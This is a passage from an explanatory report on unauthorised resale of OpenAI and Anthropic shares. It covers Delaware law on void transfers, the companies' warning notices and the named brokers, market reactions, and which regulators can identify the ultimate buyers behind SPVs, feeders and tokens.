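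That helps the labs less than it seems to. The directors hadn't disputed that a breach of the agreement would make the shares void, so she expressly did not analyse the point. The case also concerned new shares issued by a company, not a holder's resale. *Genger v. TR Investors* (2011) did involve a holder who transferred a corporation's stock in breach of a stockholders' agreement. He argued that the other side had since ratified the transfers. The Supreme Court found that the other side had always treated them as void, so it didn't have to decide whether ratification was available as a defence.

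Valihura stressed in the XRI appeal that corporations have less freedom of contract than LLCs. She cited *CCSB Financial Corp. v. Totta*, decided two months earlier, in which the Supreme Court refused to let a corporation's charter shield directors from claims that they had breached their duty of loyalty. By the same logic, a lab's directors who refused a buyer to protect their own seats could have to defend the refusal in court, however broad the company's consent rule.

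The law has since moved further away from incurable voidness. In 2021 the Delaware legislature let LLCs ratify some void acts, though the court in the XRI appeal read the change as not covering breaches by members. In June 2026 Laster, the judge who had asked for a new rule in the XRI case, wrote in a footnote to *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (Laster, 2026) that the legislature had "since abrogated the concept of incurable contractual voidness", citing a 2025 act. He did not say whether the act covers corporate bylaws as well as LLC agreements, or whether it applies to older transfers.

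For corporations, the Delaware Supreme Court's January 2026 decision in *Moelis* points the same way. A pension fund had challenged an agreement that gave a company's founder and controlling stockholder broad powers over its board. The court held that the disputed terms were at most voidable, according to Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the fund lost because it had waited too long to sue.

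The test in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* is whether the company had any lawful way to reach the same result, according to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026). If it did, the act is only voidable. A lab's board could have approved Ana's sale to Elm, so on this test her unapproved sale would be voidable too. This extends *Moelis* beyond its facts, because the case was about limits on a board, not a shareholder's resale. None of these cases involved an AI lab.

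OpenAI's for-profit arm was an LLC until it reorganised as a corporation in October 2025, so the LLC cases are the closer guide to earlier sales of its equity.

An unapproved sale of a lab's stock today is therefore probably voidable, even if the bylaws call it void. This helps a buyer only if the lab has acted as if it accepted the sale. An SPV that a lab entered on its ledger and dealt with for years has a decent argument that the lab did. This could matter at Anthropic, where Garfinkle reported that some SPVs were on the cap table despite the company's ban. A buyer whom the lab has never recognised has almost no argument, because a lab can refuse a voidable sale as well as a void one.

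### Can a lab forbid the sale of "any interest" in its stock?

Both labs have claimed control over more than who is recorded as a shareholder. Anthropic's restriction covered "any interest" in its stock, and OpenAI's covers indirect transfers and pledges. Read broadly, these terms would include a forward contract, a stake in an SPV, and a token whose price follows the shares.

The labs have a good case against their own shareholders. Besides the types of restriction it lists, Section 202 permits "any other lawful restriction" on transfers or on the amount of stock a person may own. A holder can promise not to sell the economic benefit of the shares, just as they can promise not to sell the shares. Delaware courts have enforced broad promises of this kind. In *Eureka VIII v. Niagara Falls Holdings* (2006), the Court of Chancery found that an LLC member had broken its agreement by indirectly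 transferring its interest to a creditor. In the XRI case, Laster treated the transfer to Blue and the loan as one transaction, and so found that Holifield had received something in return.

The same case also suggests limits. XRI's agreement separately banned members from encumbering their units, for instance by pledging them. Holifield's lender had a right to the proceeds once they reached him or his companies, but no claim on the units themselves. Laster called it a "close" question whether this broke the ban, and didn't decide it. A forward contract or a total return swap might raise a similar question if the lab's rule didn't mention such contracts. Delaware's default LLC rules also let a member freely transfer a share of the profits but protect the other members from an unwanted co-manager, on the view that a passive investor is easier to tolerate.

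The claim that a transfer is void is weakest against outsiders. Under section 202, a company can enforce a restriction against the holder of the shares and anyone who takes the shares from the holder. When Dana sold her part of Elm, neither she nor the fund that bought it fell into either group. They transferred an interest in Elm under Elm's operating agreement, and the lab's shares did not change hands. If the lab had made Elm promise to block such sales, it could act against Elm. Without that promise, it is hard to see how a lab's bylaws could cancel a contract between two parties who never agreed to them. OpenAI conceded in its notice that not every offer of exposure to its equity is a problem, although it also said that it doesn't endorse any unauthorised ones.

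A lab can still make an outsider's investment worthless by refusing to recognise a vehicle that bought shares without approval. The contract in which Dana sold her one-fifth interest in the vehicle would remain valid, but the vehicle would own no shares.

### What a lab can do to a shareholder who breaks the rules

The company's simplest response is to refuse to record the sale, which leaves the buyer with a claim only against the seller. The outcome was similar in *Paul v. Chromalytics* (1975), a Delaware case about a promissory note, which is a written promise to pay. A man had acquired the note in breach of a ban on assigning it. The court held that he couldn't sue the company that owed the money but could sue the person who had sold him the note.

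A lab can also sue the seller for damages, but it has to show a loss. XRI's loss was the money it spent on a Texas lawsuit that Holifield's lender had brought against it. The Supreme Court held that XRI could recover damages even though it had gone along with the transfer. The court also sent back the question of whether Holifield must repay legal costs that XRI had advanced to him, which depended on whether he had acted wilfully or with gross negligence. If Ana quietly sells to Elm and nobody sues, a lab may struggle to quantify its loss.

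OpenAI warned that unauthorised deals "may result in the invalidation of the underlying equity", which means the seller could lose the shares. But a void transfer does not by itself take the shares away from the seller. When the courts held that Holifield's transfer was void, the effect was that he had owned the units all along, and XRI had to rely on its rights as a lender to take them. Likewise, if Ana's sale to Elm is void, Ana still has 10,000 valid shares.

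To take a holder's shares, the lab needs a separate right, such as a forced sale or a buyback at a set price. Section 202 permits both, and the Delaware courts upheld a forced transfer in *Capano v. Wilmington Country Club*, where a club organised as a stock corporation expelled a member and required him to give up his shares. Phixios tried to revoke shares under a restriction that did not bind the holder, and lost. OpenAI used to have a broad right to redeem employees' stakes but promised in 2024 not to enforce it, so whether it can carry out its threat depends on what else its shareholders have signed.

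## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic banned unauthorised resale?

OpenAI and Anthropic, both private at the time, already had transfer restrictions when they began warning the public about them, OpenAI in July 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026. The warnings were for people who had no agreement with either company and might be about to pay for shares that the company would refuse to recognise. Token prices fell and some brokers changed their listings, but neither company is publicly known to have taken shares away from anyone.

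### OpenAI's notice of July 2025

OpenAI published its notice on 16 July 2025, two weeks after its public dispute with Robinhood over tokens linked to OpenAI shares. The notice listed four kinds of unauthorised offer: sales of OpenAI equity, stakes in SPVs that own the equity, tokens based on either, and forward contracts. Most press coverage came in August, including a 24 August report by the Indian news agency IANS, *OpenAI warns against unauthorised equity transactions via various means, including SPVs*.

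OpenAI's employees would soon be able to sell shares in an approved tender, which Clark had reported eight days before IANS covered the notice. The unofficial market therefore mattered most to holders excluded from the tender, such as small funds and employees who had held their shares for less than two years.

### How Anthropic turned against SPVs

Anthropic once raised a lot of money through SPVs. When Menlo led Anthropic's $750 million funding round in 2024, about $500 million came through a vehicle set up for the deal, and the rest came from Menlo's own fund and people at the firm, according to The Next Web (2026). SPVs also bought most of the Anthropic shares that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold. OnlyCFO reports that these buyers got waivers of the right of first refusal and apparently had board approval from Anthropic. The buyers' names are in public court records.

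Anthropic soon no longer knew who the owners were. Many of the vehicles that bought from FTX sold interests to family offices (firms that manage one wealthy family's money) and to small investors, and some of those buyers resold them through a third layer. Anthropic had approved the first vehicle in each chain, but the later sales are void under its current policy.

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic stopped accepting SPV money in new rounds. It was raising about $5 billion at a $170 billion valuation, and it told Menlo specifically to invest its own capital this time, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Telecom Live's *OpenAI-rival Anthropic sets limits on how investors can participate*. Anthropic could easily enforce this because it was issuing the shares and could refuse the money. It had much less power over existing shares, whose holders could look for buyers without telling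 the company.

Anthropic published its notice on 11 February 2026. The early version drew attention mainly for its warning about scams and fake share certificates. On 12 May Anthropic added the names of eight firms that it said were offering shares in breach of its restrictions (Sun, *Anthropic warns investors to avoid certain secondary market sellers*).

### The two notices compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
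|---|---|---|
| Whose consent a seller needs | OpenAI's, in writing, before the transfer | The board of directors' |
| What the restriction covers | All equity, transferred directly or indirectly, including pledges | Preferred and common stock, and "any interest" in it |
| SPVs | Forbidden without consent | Forbidden outright |
| Tokens and forward contracts | A violation if unauthorised | Likely to be an investment that "may have no value" |
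| Consequence for the buyer | The sale is void and has no economic value | The sale is void and gives no stockholder rights |
| Consequence for the seller | Possible loss of the shares, and liability under securities law | None stated |
| Promise to enforce | Yes, "vigorously" | None |
| Firms named | None | Eight in May 2026, one by October |

OpenAI accepts that some offers of exposure to its equity are legitimate and gives an address at its legal department for reporting sellers. Anthropic tells readers to assume that any offer is invalid, even an indirect one. Anthropic's rule is easier for a buyer to follow, but it does not clearly account for the SPVs the company had itself approved. The notice forbids SPVs "to acquire" the stock, which on a narrow reading does not affect a vehicle that bought with approval in 2024. Yet in the October 2026 version Anthropic also declares that it does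 not recognise "SPV-based interests", with no exception for the vehicles it had approved. An investor in Menlo's 2024 vehicle almost certainly had a sound holding but could not have learned that from the notice.

Anthropic lists a seller's failure to produce documents showing board approval as a warning sign, which gives buyers one useful test. Someone who buys directly from an employee can ask for those documents. An investor in Cedar, the vehicle that invested in Birch, can get them only if Birch's sponsor has them and passes them on. Even then, board approval of Birch's purchase would not cover Cedar's.

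The companies also warn different people. OpenAI threatens the seller, who could lose shares that have become very valuable, although OpenAI would need a separate contractual right to take them. Anthropic warns almost entirely the buyer, which may be more practical, since a buyer who believes the warning has no reason to pay, and the seller then has nobody to sell to.

### The eight firms and their replies

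Anthropic named Forge Global, Hiive, Sydecar, Open Door Partners, Lionheart Ventures, UpMarket, Unicorns Exchange and Pachamama. Forge and Hiive are marketplaces, while Sydecar does administrative work for people who set up SPVs.

Forge objected at once, telling Bloomberg that it never handles a sale without the issuer's explicit approval and that it was working with Anthropic to get its name removed. It also put a warning on its Anthropic listing that Anthropic would not recognise sales its board had not approved, according to Quartz. Hiive likewise said that issuers approved every transfer it handled.

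Forge's and Hiive's replies can both be true without Anthropic being wrong, because they described completed transfers, while Anthropic was also complaining about offers. A marketplace can advertise Anthropic shares, collect the names of interested buyers and publish a price before anyone asks Anthropic to approve a transfer.

Sydecar said it required sponsors to attest that they had reviewed the documents on whether the shares could be transferred, and that it needed consent from the companies providing the shares. The first check relies on the word of the sponsor, who earns the fees. In late 2025, after Anthropic had told investors that it did not want SPV money, KCA Select Ventures was offering accredited investors a stake in Anthropic at a valuation of about $350 billion, with registration through Sydecar. The offer does not establish whether the investors ever got an interest in real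 shares or whether Anthropic had made an exception.

Unicorns Exchange called itself a matchmaking service whose users were responsible for assessing their own deals. Its managing partner, Idan Miller, told Sun that the firm had stopped offering Anthropic shares after the notice and added, "We hope the company will reconsider." The other four firms did not respond to Bloomberg.

Anthropic soon began removing firms from the list. Forge and Lionheart were gone by 22 May, when Garfinkle reported on the market, and by October only Unicorns Exchange remained, even though it had said it had stopped. Anthropic has not publicly explained the removals and declined to comment for Garfinkle's story. Forge may have come off early because it had asked to be removed and had added the warning to its site, but no such explanation is available for most of the others. Anthropic added a caution that removing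 a firm does not mean Anthropic approves any vehicle connected with it, so a buyer can't treat a firm's absence from the list as clearance.

Anthropic also softened an accusation. In May the notice described anyone selling Anthropic shares to the general public as likely "either engaged in fraud or" offering something that might have no value. By October Anthropic had removed the words about fraud from that sentence. It has not explained this edit either, but it may have worried about a defamation claim, since the accusation had appeared on the same page as the names of eight firms.

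### How investors reacted in May 2026

The clearest price reaction was in PreStocks' tokens. The Anthropic token fell 38% and the OpenAI token fell 46%, according to The Block's *Anthropic, OpenAI tokenized PreStocks on Solana plunge after unauthorized equity transfer warnings* (2026). Sun reported a larger fall for the Anthropic token, as much as 46%, to $762. The figures probably differ because the outlets recorded the price at different times.

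The token fell 46% to $762, which implies an earlier price of about $1,410. Each dollar of the token's price represented $1 billion of company value, so Anthropic's implied valuation dropped from about $1.41 trillion to $762 billion. Anthropic was then arranging to sell new shares at a valuation of $900 billion. Token buyers had been paying 57% more than the price in that round before the fall, and 15% less at the low point.

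Nothing in the notice made Anthropic's business less valuable, so the fall mostly reflected doubts about whether valid shares backed the tokens. Perpetual futures, which have no shares to invalidate, fell less and only briefly, which fits that reading. The size of the token's fall is a less reliable measure of those doubts, because so few people traded it that a handful of anxious sellers could move the price sharply.

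By The Block's figures, OpenAI's token fell further than Anthropic's. This is odd because OpenAI's notice was ten months old and only Anthropic's had changed. Perhaps traders had ignored OpenAI's warning until they saw Anthropic's and looked at it again.

The effect on listed funds is harder to establish. RealClearMarkets published a claim of "sharp declines" in funds with indirect Anthropic holdings but gave no figures, and these funds often move sharply for other reasons. In March, two months before Anthropic named the firms, Fundrise's listed fund fell 31% in a day after the short seller Citron announced a bet against it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fund With Stakes in Anthropic, SpaceX Plunges After Short Report* (2026). It still closed at $262, almost 14 times its estimated pre-listing asset value of $18.97 a share. Destiny Tech100 fell 21.7% in a day in late May, but Quiver Quantitative's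 *Destiny Tech100 slides as investors digest updated $1B at-the-market share-sale disclosure* attributes this mainly to the fund's plan to sell up to $1 billion of its own new shares.

Investors who had bought through private vehicles had no price to watch and mostly asked each other what they owned. "Are we screwed?" one person wrote in a WhatsApp group for family offices with several hundred members, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Stock Crackdown Jolts Buyers in Pre-IPO AI Startups* (2026). People asked similar questions on X, Reddit and Chinese-language social media, and a week after the update they had few answers. The Chinese-language posts suggest that the market reached well beyond the usual American investors, though a post's language doesn't show its writer's location or citizenship.

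Alon Kapen, a lawyer at Farrell Fritz, told Bloomberg that Anthropic had called the SPVs void rather than voidable. He said this essentially left their investors without a claim against the company, and that many had bought "an empty box". Farrell Fritz's *Anthropic sends jolt through market for buying shares in hot pre-IPO startups* adds that he expected the courts to settle the matter. But SPV investors normally have no claim against the lab anyway. "An empty box" is also too strong for vehicles that Anthropic had approved, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's use of the word "void" binds a court.

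### Has either company enforced its ban?

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to have cancelled a holder's shares, sued over an unapproved sale or disciplined an employee for one. Neither company has announced that it refused a particular transfer. OpenAI promised vigorous enforcement in July 2025, but it is not known to have acted even against the vehicle behind Robinhood's tokens, though it had publicly disowned the tokens.

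Labs may well have refused sales in private. A lab has no need to announce that it rejected a sale, and the seller and buyer have little to gain from announcing it. Anthropic seems to have routinely turned down direct transfers, though it declined to tell Axios whether it ever approved any.

Axios predicted in May that Anthropic would do little to enforce its ban, because a legal fight over small holders could delay its IPO. Anthropic listed six months later without announcing any action against unapproved holders, and its shares closed up 17% on the first day, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*.

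A lawsuit could also have weakened Anthropic's warning. If a judge had ruled that Anthropic had accepted one vehicle by dealing with it for years, other vehicles with a similar history would have cited the ruling. As long as no court had ruled, the warning could frighten buyers at almost no cost to the company.

Public authorities brought cases in 2026 over the alleged theft of investors' money, not over broken transfer restrictions. In the Beyond Alpha case, the SEC accuses two men of defrauding 35 investors of more than $8.7 million. They allegedly advertised net returns of 153% on a trading fund that lost money in 13 of 14 months, and put less than half of the nearly $6 million they raised for pre-IPO deals into those deals (Oreskovic, 2026, *When pre-IPO shares are too good to be true*). One of the men called the allegations "completely false". Fraud cases like this pose no legal risk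 to an SPV that buys shares without the lab's consent but is honest with its investors.

New offers kept appearing after each warning. In March 2026, a month after Anthropic first published its notice, a buyer on Gracia Group's site sought Anthropic stock through an SPV. In May, BCP Newsletter promoted notes linked to Anthropic at a valuation above $900 billion. The newsletter promised "exclusive access", a phrase very close to one on Anthropic's list of warning signs, and forecast a listing in 2027 at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion or more. Offers of SPV stakes and tokens were still circulating four days after Anthropic filed for its IPO on 26 October, according to Stone (2026), in *Anthropic Pre-IPO Shares Offer?*.

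Some of these sellers may have offered shares without ever finding any shares or buyers. Nobody has counted the vehicles before and after the notices, so the notices may have reduced the trade without ending it. Unicorns Exchange's withdrawal and Forge's new warning are the best evidence that the notices had some effect on brokers.

### Why restrict resale at all?

Both companies present their notices as protection for investors. The SEC's cases show that fraud is a real danger, but it doesn't explain the whole policy. A lab could protect buyers from sellers who have no shares by confirming, on request, whether a given vehicle is on its ledger. Anthropic instead bans even SPVs that do have shares to buy, which has more to do with who owns the company than with preventing fraud.

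OnlyCFO says companies commonly restrict resale because they do not want competitors or strangers as shareholders. In late April 2026, Anthropic gave investors 48 hours to say how much they wanted to invest in its new round. One market insider told Garfinkle that ten money managers alone wanted $200 billion of the shares, and that investors might be seeking to put as much as $1 trillion into $30 billion to $50 billion of stock. A company with that much demand can choose its investors, and an unapproved resale lets someone in without its consent.

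The demand figures may be inflated. Unicorns Exchange said it had received more than 50 inquiries in about 90 days, worth over $1 trillion in total. That is up to $20 billion per inquiry, and the total is more than Anthropic was worth in its funding round. Buyers probably contacted several brokers about the same money, and brokers have an incentive to add up inquiries without checking for duplicates. Demand was still very large even if the true figure was a tenth of the reported total.

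In May 2026, secondary platforms were valuing Anthropic at about $1 trillion, more than the $900 billion valuation it was seeking from new investors, so outside sales gave those investors no cheaper alternative. Ike Brannon's suggestion in RealClearMarkets that the motive was to protect the price of the next round therefore does not fit that market well. It would make more sense for a company whose secondary price has fallen below its last round.

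Neither company cites staff retention as a reason for banning outside sales, though a ban could help with it. If employees can sell only in company-run tenders, and need a year or two of service to take part, those who want to cash out have a reason to stay until the next tender. The effect is probably modest once employees have served the required time, because they can then leave and still sell.

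Companies also restrict transfers to limit their number of record holders, but that doesn't justify banning SPVs specifically, because an SPV normally counts as one holder.

Anthropic's IPO may better explain the timing. OnlyCFO notes that a messy list of shareholders can delay a listing or a sale of the company, and Anthropic named the eight firms five months before it filed publicly. But SpaceX listed in June 2026 even though it had reportedly let many SPVs and other secondary buyers onto its shareholder list, so a tidy list may save lawyers some work but evidently isn't essential.

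### The case against the bans

Brannon was mainly concerned about employees. He argued that most of a start-up employee's pay comes as stock, so Anthropic's staff had nearly all their wealth in one company and good reason to sell some of it before its value fell. He saw the restrictions as part of a pattern in which Anthropic acted less like an ordinary business and more like an institution with a mission, with unusual control over its owners. But the restrictions were not unusual. According to Axios, most start-ups require board approval for transfers of common stock, and restrictions on preferred stock become much more common at very high valuations.

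Neither company seems to have answered this criticism directly, but their tender offers partly address it. OpenAI completed one three months after its July 2025 notice, and Anthropic was planning one around the time it published its own notice. Employees who could sell millions of dollars of stock in a tender have little reason to complain about the ban. Recent hires who need money before the next sale have more reason, as do small early investors, because these sales were for current and former staff.

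Hari Raghavan, an investor and founder, raised a different objection with Garfinkle. He compared demand for Anthropic shares to steam in a pressure cooker, which would explode without "clean paths" to let the steam out. On this view, a lab that closes the approved routes pushes buyers into forward contracts and stacked vehicles, where fees are higher and the lab sees less. Raghavan was not a neutral observer, since he was starting a fund with Clara Vydyanath, a veteran of the private share market. His argument is still plausible, and SPVs' growing use of forwards is consistent with it.

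The FTX shares complicate his argument. Anthropic apparently approved those buyers, but their investors added extra layers anyway because more people wanted the shares than could get them directly. Approving more vehicles might have reduced the number of secret contracts, but Anthropic would still not have known who had invested through each one unless it also required them to disclose their investors and any later changes.

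Anat Alon-Beck, a law professor, called the crackdown a "reckoning" for private markets, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Anthropic sends jolt through market for buying shares in hot pre-IPO startups* (2026). She said it raised the question of whether private companies worth a trillion dollars should have to follow the disclosure rules for public ones. Those rules would give buyers audited accounts, but they would not necessarily reveal the small investors behind an SPV.

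## Who can find out who the final buyer is?

Someone nearly always knows the final buyer's name. With an SPV, it is usually the sponsor or the administrator, and neither the lab nor any government agency receives the name automatically. It is harder to determine who can make the sponsor disclose it and whether anyone would think to ask.

Suppose that Carl, who owned a tenth of Birch through a company of his own, is a foreign citizen investing $100,000 of his government's money. His company is a Delaware LLC, and he would rather nobody knew. There are six ways he can get a stake equal to 1,000 of the lab's shares. Three public bodies might want to know about it: the SEC; the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that collects information on money laundering; and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments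 for security risks.

In the table, a party "sees" a name if it has the name without asking, and "can demand" a name if it has a legal or contractual power to get it from someone who knows it.

| How Carl invests | The lab | Broker, platform or administrator | SEC | FinCEN | CFIUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved direct purchase | Sees his company; can demand his name before approving | A broker sees his name | Can demand his name from the lab or the broker | Can demand his name from his bank or broker | Can demand his name if it hears of the deal |
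| One-layer SPV (Birch) | Sees Birch; can demand his name only if Birch agreed to disclose investors | Birch's administrator sees his company and usually his name | Sees Birch's manager and number of investors; can demand the list | Can find his payment if it already suspects him; Birch's bank may know only the manager | Can demand the list if it hears of the deal |
| Offshore feeder that invests in Birch | Sees Birch; cannot reach the feeder's investors unless Birch promised their names | Birch's administrator sees the feeder; the feeder's administrator sees him | Sees Birch's manager; may need a foreign regulator's help to go further | Cannot reach him without foreign help if he pays from abroad | Can question Birch; may get no further than the feeder |
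| Forward contract with Ana | Sees Ana; can demand the buyer's name only if her contract requires her to give it | A broker, if they used one, sees his company | Can demand the contract in an investigation | Can find his payment if it already suspects him | Can demand the contract if it hears of it |
| Token bought from another trader | Cannot reach him | Sees a wallet address; gets his name only if he redeems | Sees the wallet; can demand a name from a US exchange that dealt with it | The same as the SEC | Cannot reach him unless someone identifies the wallet |
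| Listed share held through a US broker | Sees a nominee; can ask for his company's name, but he can object | Sees his name | Can demand his name from the broker | Can demand his name from the broker | Can demand his name if it has a reason to look |

### What the lab can learn from its ledger

The ledger lists each record holder's name and address, but not who is behind that holder. The lab has its best chance to learn more before it approves a purchase. After that, it can insist only on the information Carl's company agreed to provide.

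A forward contract doesn't change the ledger, so the lab depends on Ana to disclose it. The lab could require every employee who wants to join a tender offer to certify that they haven't promised their shares to anyone. If Ana certified this falsely, the lab would have grounds to act against her, but it still wouldn't know Carl's name.

Once a company lists, its ledger shows less about who owns its shares. Most listed US shares are registered to Cede & Co., a nominee for the central depository that holds shares for brokers and banks. Now that Anthropic is listed, it can ask brokers for the names of customers who have not objected to disclosure, so Carl can stay off that list by objecting. But his US broker has his name, and the SEC can demand it. Listing has therefore made it harder for Anthropic to identify a small owner and easier for the government to do so. Very large holders have their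 own disclosure duties.

### What banks, brokers and administrators check

US banks and brokers must identify the people who open accounts with them. When the customer is a company, eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* requires the bank or broker to get the names of one person who runs the company and every individual who owns 25% or more of it, directly or through other companies. Carl owns all of his company, so its bank has his name.

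Birch's bank knows much less, because the rule is more lenient with pooled investment vehicles. If an SEC-registered adviser runs Birch, the bank doesn't have to identify any owner. If the adviser is not registered, the bank needs only the name of someone in charge. FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs* says that ownership of these vehicles fluctuates, so tracking it would be impractical. That is a good reason for a hedge fund that takes in and pays out money every quarter, but a poor one for Birch, whose ten investors are supposed to stay until the lab lists.

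Removing the exception would not be enough to identify Carl, because each of Birch's investors owns 10%, which is below the 25% threshold. In *ACDC’s public comment on proposed AML Requirements for Investment Advisors* (2024), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, an advocacy group, called the threshold "essentially useless for private funds". It found that about 68% of the funds in its data had five or more owners. If five owners hold equal shares, each has only 20%, though some of these funds will have one owner with more than 25%.

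A bank may also accept what the customer's representative tells it, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. FinCEN's rules forbid naming a stand-in instead of the real owner, but a bank that is told a plausible lie has no duty to investigate the ownership structure. Since February 2026 a bank may limit its checks to a company's first account, to cases where it has reason to doubt the earlier answer, and to whatever its own risk procedures require, so if Carl sold his company next year, its bank might not find out. On 17 November FinCEN proposed writing the February relief into the rule, with comments due by 19 January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

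The gap at Birch's bank also affects investigators who already have a suspect. FinCEN can ask banks across the country whether a named person suspected of money laundering or terrorism has an account or recent transactions. If Carl invested in Birch from a bank abroad, Birch's bank would answer that it has no such customer, and FinCEN would not ask the sponsor, who does have his name. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective considers this potentially dangerous because investigators may conclude that the suspect has no money in the United States.

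Administrators usually have the best list of an SPV's investors. The federal rule does not cover them, so what they check depends largely on their contract with the sponsor. Sanctions law, which applies to everyone in the United States, forbids them to deal with people on the Treasury's sanctions lists, so they have a reason to compare investors' names with those lists. Comparing names does not help much if an investor is on no list or is a feeder.

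A feeder is a vehicle that collects money from a group of investors and passes it on to another fund. Foreign investors often have an ordinary reason to use one, since it can spare them from filing US tax returns. Birch's administrator may check the feeder's manager and accept a written assurance that somebody offshore has checked the feeder's investors. Carl's name is then on file in an office in the Cayman Islands, and Birch may be unable to give it to the lab even if the lab has a contractual right to ask.

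How much PreStocks knows about a token holder depends on where the holder bought the token. If they bought it from another trader, PreStocks knows only their wallet address. Investigators can follow the token between wallets on the public blockchain, and they get a name if one of those wallets belongs to a customer of an exchange that checks identities.

### What the SEC's forms leave out

If Birch raises its money under the usual private-sale exemptions, it must file Form D with the SEC within 15 days of its first sale to an investor. Anyone can read the form online. It lists Birch's name and address, its managers and promoters, the amount it has raised and the number of people who have invested. It has no space for the investors' names or nationalities, or for the company whose shares Birch plans to buy.

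Ana doesn't file a Form D when she sells her shares to Birch, because the form is for the issuer of a security and she is only reselling. An offshore feeder that sells only to people outside the United States can rely on a different exemption and normally doesn't file one either.

Investment advisers file Form ADV, which is also public. It lists each private fund an adviser manages, with the number of beneficial owners and the percentage of the fund owned by people outside the United States. Smaller advisers and venture firms that are exempt from full SEC registration still have to report this, but a sponsor who is not an investment adviser, or who is supervised by a state, may file nothing with the SEC. If Carl were Birch's only foreign investor, the Form ADV entry for Birch would show ten owners and 10% foreign ownership, but it would not name him.

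The form doesn't list the private companies in which a fund has invested, so officials can't use the filings to look up which funds hold OpenAI's shares. Officials also can't look up a fund's investors in the filings.

Form PF gives more detail about the types of investors in a fund, but it is confidential. Only registered advisers with at least $150 million in private funds must file it, according to the SEC's *Private Fund Statistics*, so the sponsor of a few small SPVs is exempt. Coverage may also shrink. McDermott's *SEC, CFTC propose streamlined Form PF* reports that in 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed to stop requiring separate reports on most feeder funds and on passive vehicles, to avoid duplicate filings.

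Private funds can keep their investors' names out of public filings, as critics often object, but the SEC can examine an adviser's records or demand the list of investors in an investigation. It would need a reason to choose Birch from among tens of thousands of vehicles. Elly Rostoum wrote for CEPA, a foreign policy institute, that private equity firms do not have to disclose who their investors are. *Made in America, funded by China* (2026), by Stafford Sheehan in the Washington Examiner, went further and argued that tax vehicles make foreign investors invisible to the companies they fund and to regulators. "Invisible" is too strong for regulators, given the SEC's powers. Sheehan also has a stake in the subject, since he runs a nuclear recycling company and described himself as a whistleblower in a dispute over technology transfer that is now in litigation.

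### The federal register of company owners

Congress tried to close part of this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. The act's register, run by FinCEN, opened in January 2024. Most small companies had to report the individuals who controlled them or owned at least 25%. The register was never public, but law enforcement and security agencies could search it, and banks could use it with the customer's consent.

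In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. It made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026 and said it would delete the information it held on US persons, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state must still report their foreign owners.

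The exemption is still in force, but twenty states and the District of Columbia, led by Oregon's attorney general, are challenging it in court. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) announced the lawsuit on 27 October. The coalition argues that FinCEN exempted nearly all the companies Congress meant to cover. It also wants the court to stop the deletion while the case continues. It was unclear whether FinCEN had begun deleting anything, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. If the states win, US companies may have to report again.

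Less has changed for SPVs than it seems. The original rules already exempted many investment funds, and a vehicle like Birch that did have to report would have named its manager but not Carl, whose 10% stake was below the threshold.

The change matters more for the company Carl invests through. The register would have listed him as its sole owner, so an investigator who got the company's name from Birch's administrator could have looked him up. Now the investigator has to find the company's bank and demand his name from it. FinCEN has said it will delete information about people it believes to be American, so an entry that Carl's company made in 2024 might survive, but the company wouldn't have to correct it. Because his company was formed in Delaware, it doesn't have to report him, which gives Carl an odd advantage over a foreign investor whose company was formed abroad and registered in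 the United States.

An offshore feeder usually does not appear in the register, because buying an interest in Birch does not normally require it to register in a US state. If it did register, it would have to report at most one foreign person who controls it, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements*. It would report its manager, if the manager is foreign, but not Carl.

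### The postponed rule for investment advisers

Sponsors and fund managers know more about their investors than banks do, but US law has not generally required them to meet the anti-money-laundering duties that banks have. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's 2024 *US Sectoral Illicit Finance Risk Assessment Investment Advisers* treated this as a weakness. FinCEN then published a rule for registered advisers and for the venture firms and smaller advisers exempt from registration (Federal Register, 2024). One of FinCEN's reasons was that foreign states, particularly China and Russia, were using venture funds to gain access to sensitive technology.

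The rule would require advisers to run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious activity to FinCEN. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but FinCEN (2025) postponed it to 1 January 2028 and plans to revise it. According to Davis Polk, a companion proposal on how advisers should verify their customers' identities is also under review.

Even on the original timetable, the rule would not have sent Carl's name to FinCEN automatically. But if Birch's sponsor is an adviser and notices that Carl's $100,000 came from a company with no connection to him, the rule would require the sponsor to consider filing a report, which investigators could search later. Until 2028, the sponsor can accept the money without telling anyone, unless another law applies.

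The rule also leaves out family offices. The Treasury assessed these as relatively low-risk because the source of one family's money should be easy to establish. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective disagreed, pointing out that the SEC's definition of a family spans ten generations and includes former spouses and some employees. Family offices were among the buyers of interests in the vehicles that bought Anthropic shares from FTX, so this exception covers part of the market for stakes in AI labs.

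### Why an SPV counts as one holder

Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a private company with more than $10 million in assets to register a class of its shares with the SEC and start filing public reports if the class has 2,000 record holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors. The company counts holders at the end of its financial year. The count excludes employees who received their shares under exempt pay plans, which helps a lab with thousands of them.

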